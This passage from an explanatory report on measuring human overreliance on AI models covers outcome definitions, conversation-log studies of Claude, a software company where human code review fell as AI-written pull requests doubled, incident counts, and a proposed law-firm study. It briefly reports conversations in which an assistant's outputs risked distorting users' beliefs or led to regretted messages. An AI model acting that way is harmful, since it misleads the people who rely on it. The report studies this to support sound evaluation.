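Under the outcome-based definition mentioned earlier, a person overrelies on the model when they rely on it and don't get the outcome they wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person gets that outcome. A person underrelies when they don't rely on the model and don't get the outcome, but could have got it only by relying on the model.

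Suppose 100 clients want to leave their leases without a penalty, and each follows a memo that nobody checked:

| | Client avoids a penalty | Client pays a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound memo | 82 | 8 |
| Memo with a serious error | 8 | 2 |

The definition counts the ten clients who paid a penalty as cases of overreliance. Eight of them had sound memos but were unlucky, perhaps because a court read an unclear clause in an unexpected way. Another eight clients had faulty memos but escaped a penalty, perhaps because they had given notice long before it was due. The number of penalties happens to match the number of faulty memos, but only two clients are in both groups.

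The definition also counts underreliance only if relying on the model would have led to success, but it counts overreliance even if the user would have failed without the model. If 15 of these 100 clients would have paid a penalty without a memo, the memos helped on balance, yet the definition still counts ten cases of overreliance. As with the career advice, a randomized experiment could measure the average benefit, but it wouldn't show which of the ten penalties the memos caused.

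Outcomes are still worth following because they can reveal harm that graders didn't anticipate. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend waiting days or weeks for the outcomes of advice or plans. When an outcome is bad, an evaluator can then re-examine the model's work and the user's checks, without treating the outcome as proof of overreliance.

### What conversation logs can show

AI companies have records of how people use models outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured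 the potential for disempowerment, which a language model rated from none to severe.

Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% about software. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages word for word and appeared to send them with few or no changes. Others later expressed regret about messages Claude had drafted for them.

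The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, and found them for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

But classification errors could make the figures too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a person's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The 0.076% figure is about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

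Neither set of figures measures the rate of overreliance. Someone who accepts a contract summary without checking it may experience none of the effects that Sharma and colleagues looked for, and deferring to Claude on a personal matter may be what a user wants.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) is more directly about checking. In 9,830 conversations from January 2026, users were more likely to state their goal clearly (by 14.7 percentage points) when Claude produced documents, code or other finished work than when it didn't. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

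Polished work may discourage scrutiny, but Anthropic also suggests that users may test it outside the chat. Programmers usually check code by running it, which they often do elsewhere. Only 11 of the 24 behaviours in Anthropic's framework are visible in conversations.

Reliability can also vary between users. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. The same rate of acceptance could therefore be sensible for an experienced user but too high for a beginner. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would make those who stayed look more skilled.

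### When developers merge twice as much code

Workplace records show more of what happens to a model's output. In software teams, a developer proposes a change to shared code in a pull request. Colleagues may review it, and someone either accepts the change by merging it into the code or closes the request. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

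| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six percentage points. The share of reverts declined slightly. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and the number with no human review rose to about nine times its earlier level.

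These figures don't show whether the company relied on AI too much. Suppose a human review costs 50 dollars and catches half of all serious faults, and each missed fault costs 2,000 dollars. By the earlier formula, reviews are worth their cost only if fewer than 95% of changes are sound. The company could sensibly cut reviews further if 98% of the AI's changes are sound, but it needs more reviews if only 90% are. The merge rate could be the same in both cases, because people who merge without looking will accept sound and faulty changes alike. He and colleagues similarly argue that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient or automated.

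Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but they can miss a large change in quality. If developers revert one faulty change in 20, a doubling of faulty changes from 5% to 10% would raise the revert rate only from 0.25% to 0.5%. Rapid growth in the number of changes can hide even that increase, because this month's reverts may undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They reasonably treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

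A change that no human reviewed may still have been checked, since AI reviewed most of the pull requests. The evaluator should therefore estimate the reliability of the code after developers have addressed the AI reviewer's comments, not just that of the first draft.

Review rates can also vary for reasons unrelated to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organizations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, when the study's methods detected no AI-assisted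 pull requests, and it later fell below 30%.

Quick acceptance doesn't always mean less scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied were merged faster, on average, than those from people. Yet pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. The paper suggests that agents' changes may be narrower and therefore quicker to review.

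### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues' three language models unanimously labelled 147 of 1,339 reported AI incidents, or 11%, as overreliance. One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels. The researcher and the models each identified 37 cases of overreliance, but the reported precision implies that they agreed on only 26. (The paper describes the sample as half positive and half negative by the models' labels, which doesn't match the figure of 37.)

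If the same error rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 labelled incidents would be genuine overreliance, and the models would have missed about 208 more among the other 1,192. That would make 311 cases, or 23% of incidents, about twice the original share. This correction is very rough because it relies on one person's judgement and the sampling method is unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe trends and warn against stronger claims without further validation.

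Even a perfect count would not give a rate of overreliance among users. People report incidents when something goes wrong, so unchecked answers that turn out to be right rarely enter the database. The database also doesn't record how often people use AI without incident. A rise in reports could come from more careless use, more use of every kind, or more interest in reporting.

### A study that joins the parts

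A law firm could measure reliability and reliance together. An evaluator would take a random sample of recent requests to the model and sort them into kinds that lawyers recognise. Lawyers would also list tasks they had chosen not to give the model. The evaluator would then run the requests in the set-up the firm uses, and experienced lawyers would grade whether each output was fit to send.

Over the next three months, the evaluator would record which outputs lawyers used, what they changed and which sources they opened. After a random tenth of tasks, lawyers would answer a short question about what they had checked. The question might make them more careful, so a separate group would never see it. With the lawyers' agreement, the evaluator would also plant errors in a few outputs to measure how many their checks catch. Before the work reached a client, a colleague who knew where the errors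 were would correct any that remained.

Suppose the study produces these results, and the firm's bar for skipping a check is 95% for every kind of task:

| Task | Reliability (95% interval) | Accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 97% (95.1% to 98.2%) | 70% |
| Contract summaries | 93% (89% to 96%) | 60% |
| Lease memos | 80% (74% to 85%) | 45% |
| Lists of decisions | 60% (50% to 69%) | 20% |

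The firm's acceptance curve plots unchecked acceptance against reliability. The curve rises, so the lawyers have some idea of where the model is weak. They still check 30% of letters, more than the bar requires, and too few memos and lists. The interval for contract summaries includes the bar, so the evaluator can't yet say whether lawyers should check them.

If lawyers choose which outputs to check without regard to quality, they accept about nine faulty memos and eight faulty lists unchecked per 100 requests of each kind, even though they check lists far more often than memos.

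But lawyers may be able to tell which memos need checking, so the evaluator should also grade a sample of the memos they accepted unchecked. If 98% of these are sound, compared with 80% of all memos, the lawyers are choosing well which memos to check, and the 45% figure is not evidence of overreliance. If only 80% are sound, they are choosing no better than chance.

The evaluator would also track complaints, corrected filings and time spent on repairs for several months. Midway through, the evaluator would show a random half of the lawyers the reliability figures for each kind of task. If these lawyers then checked more memos and fewer letters than their colleagues, they had been checking the wrong work partly because they didn't know the figures. If they also had fewer filings to correct, the extra checks helped.
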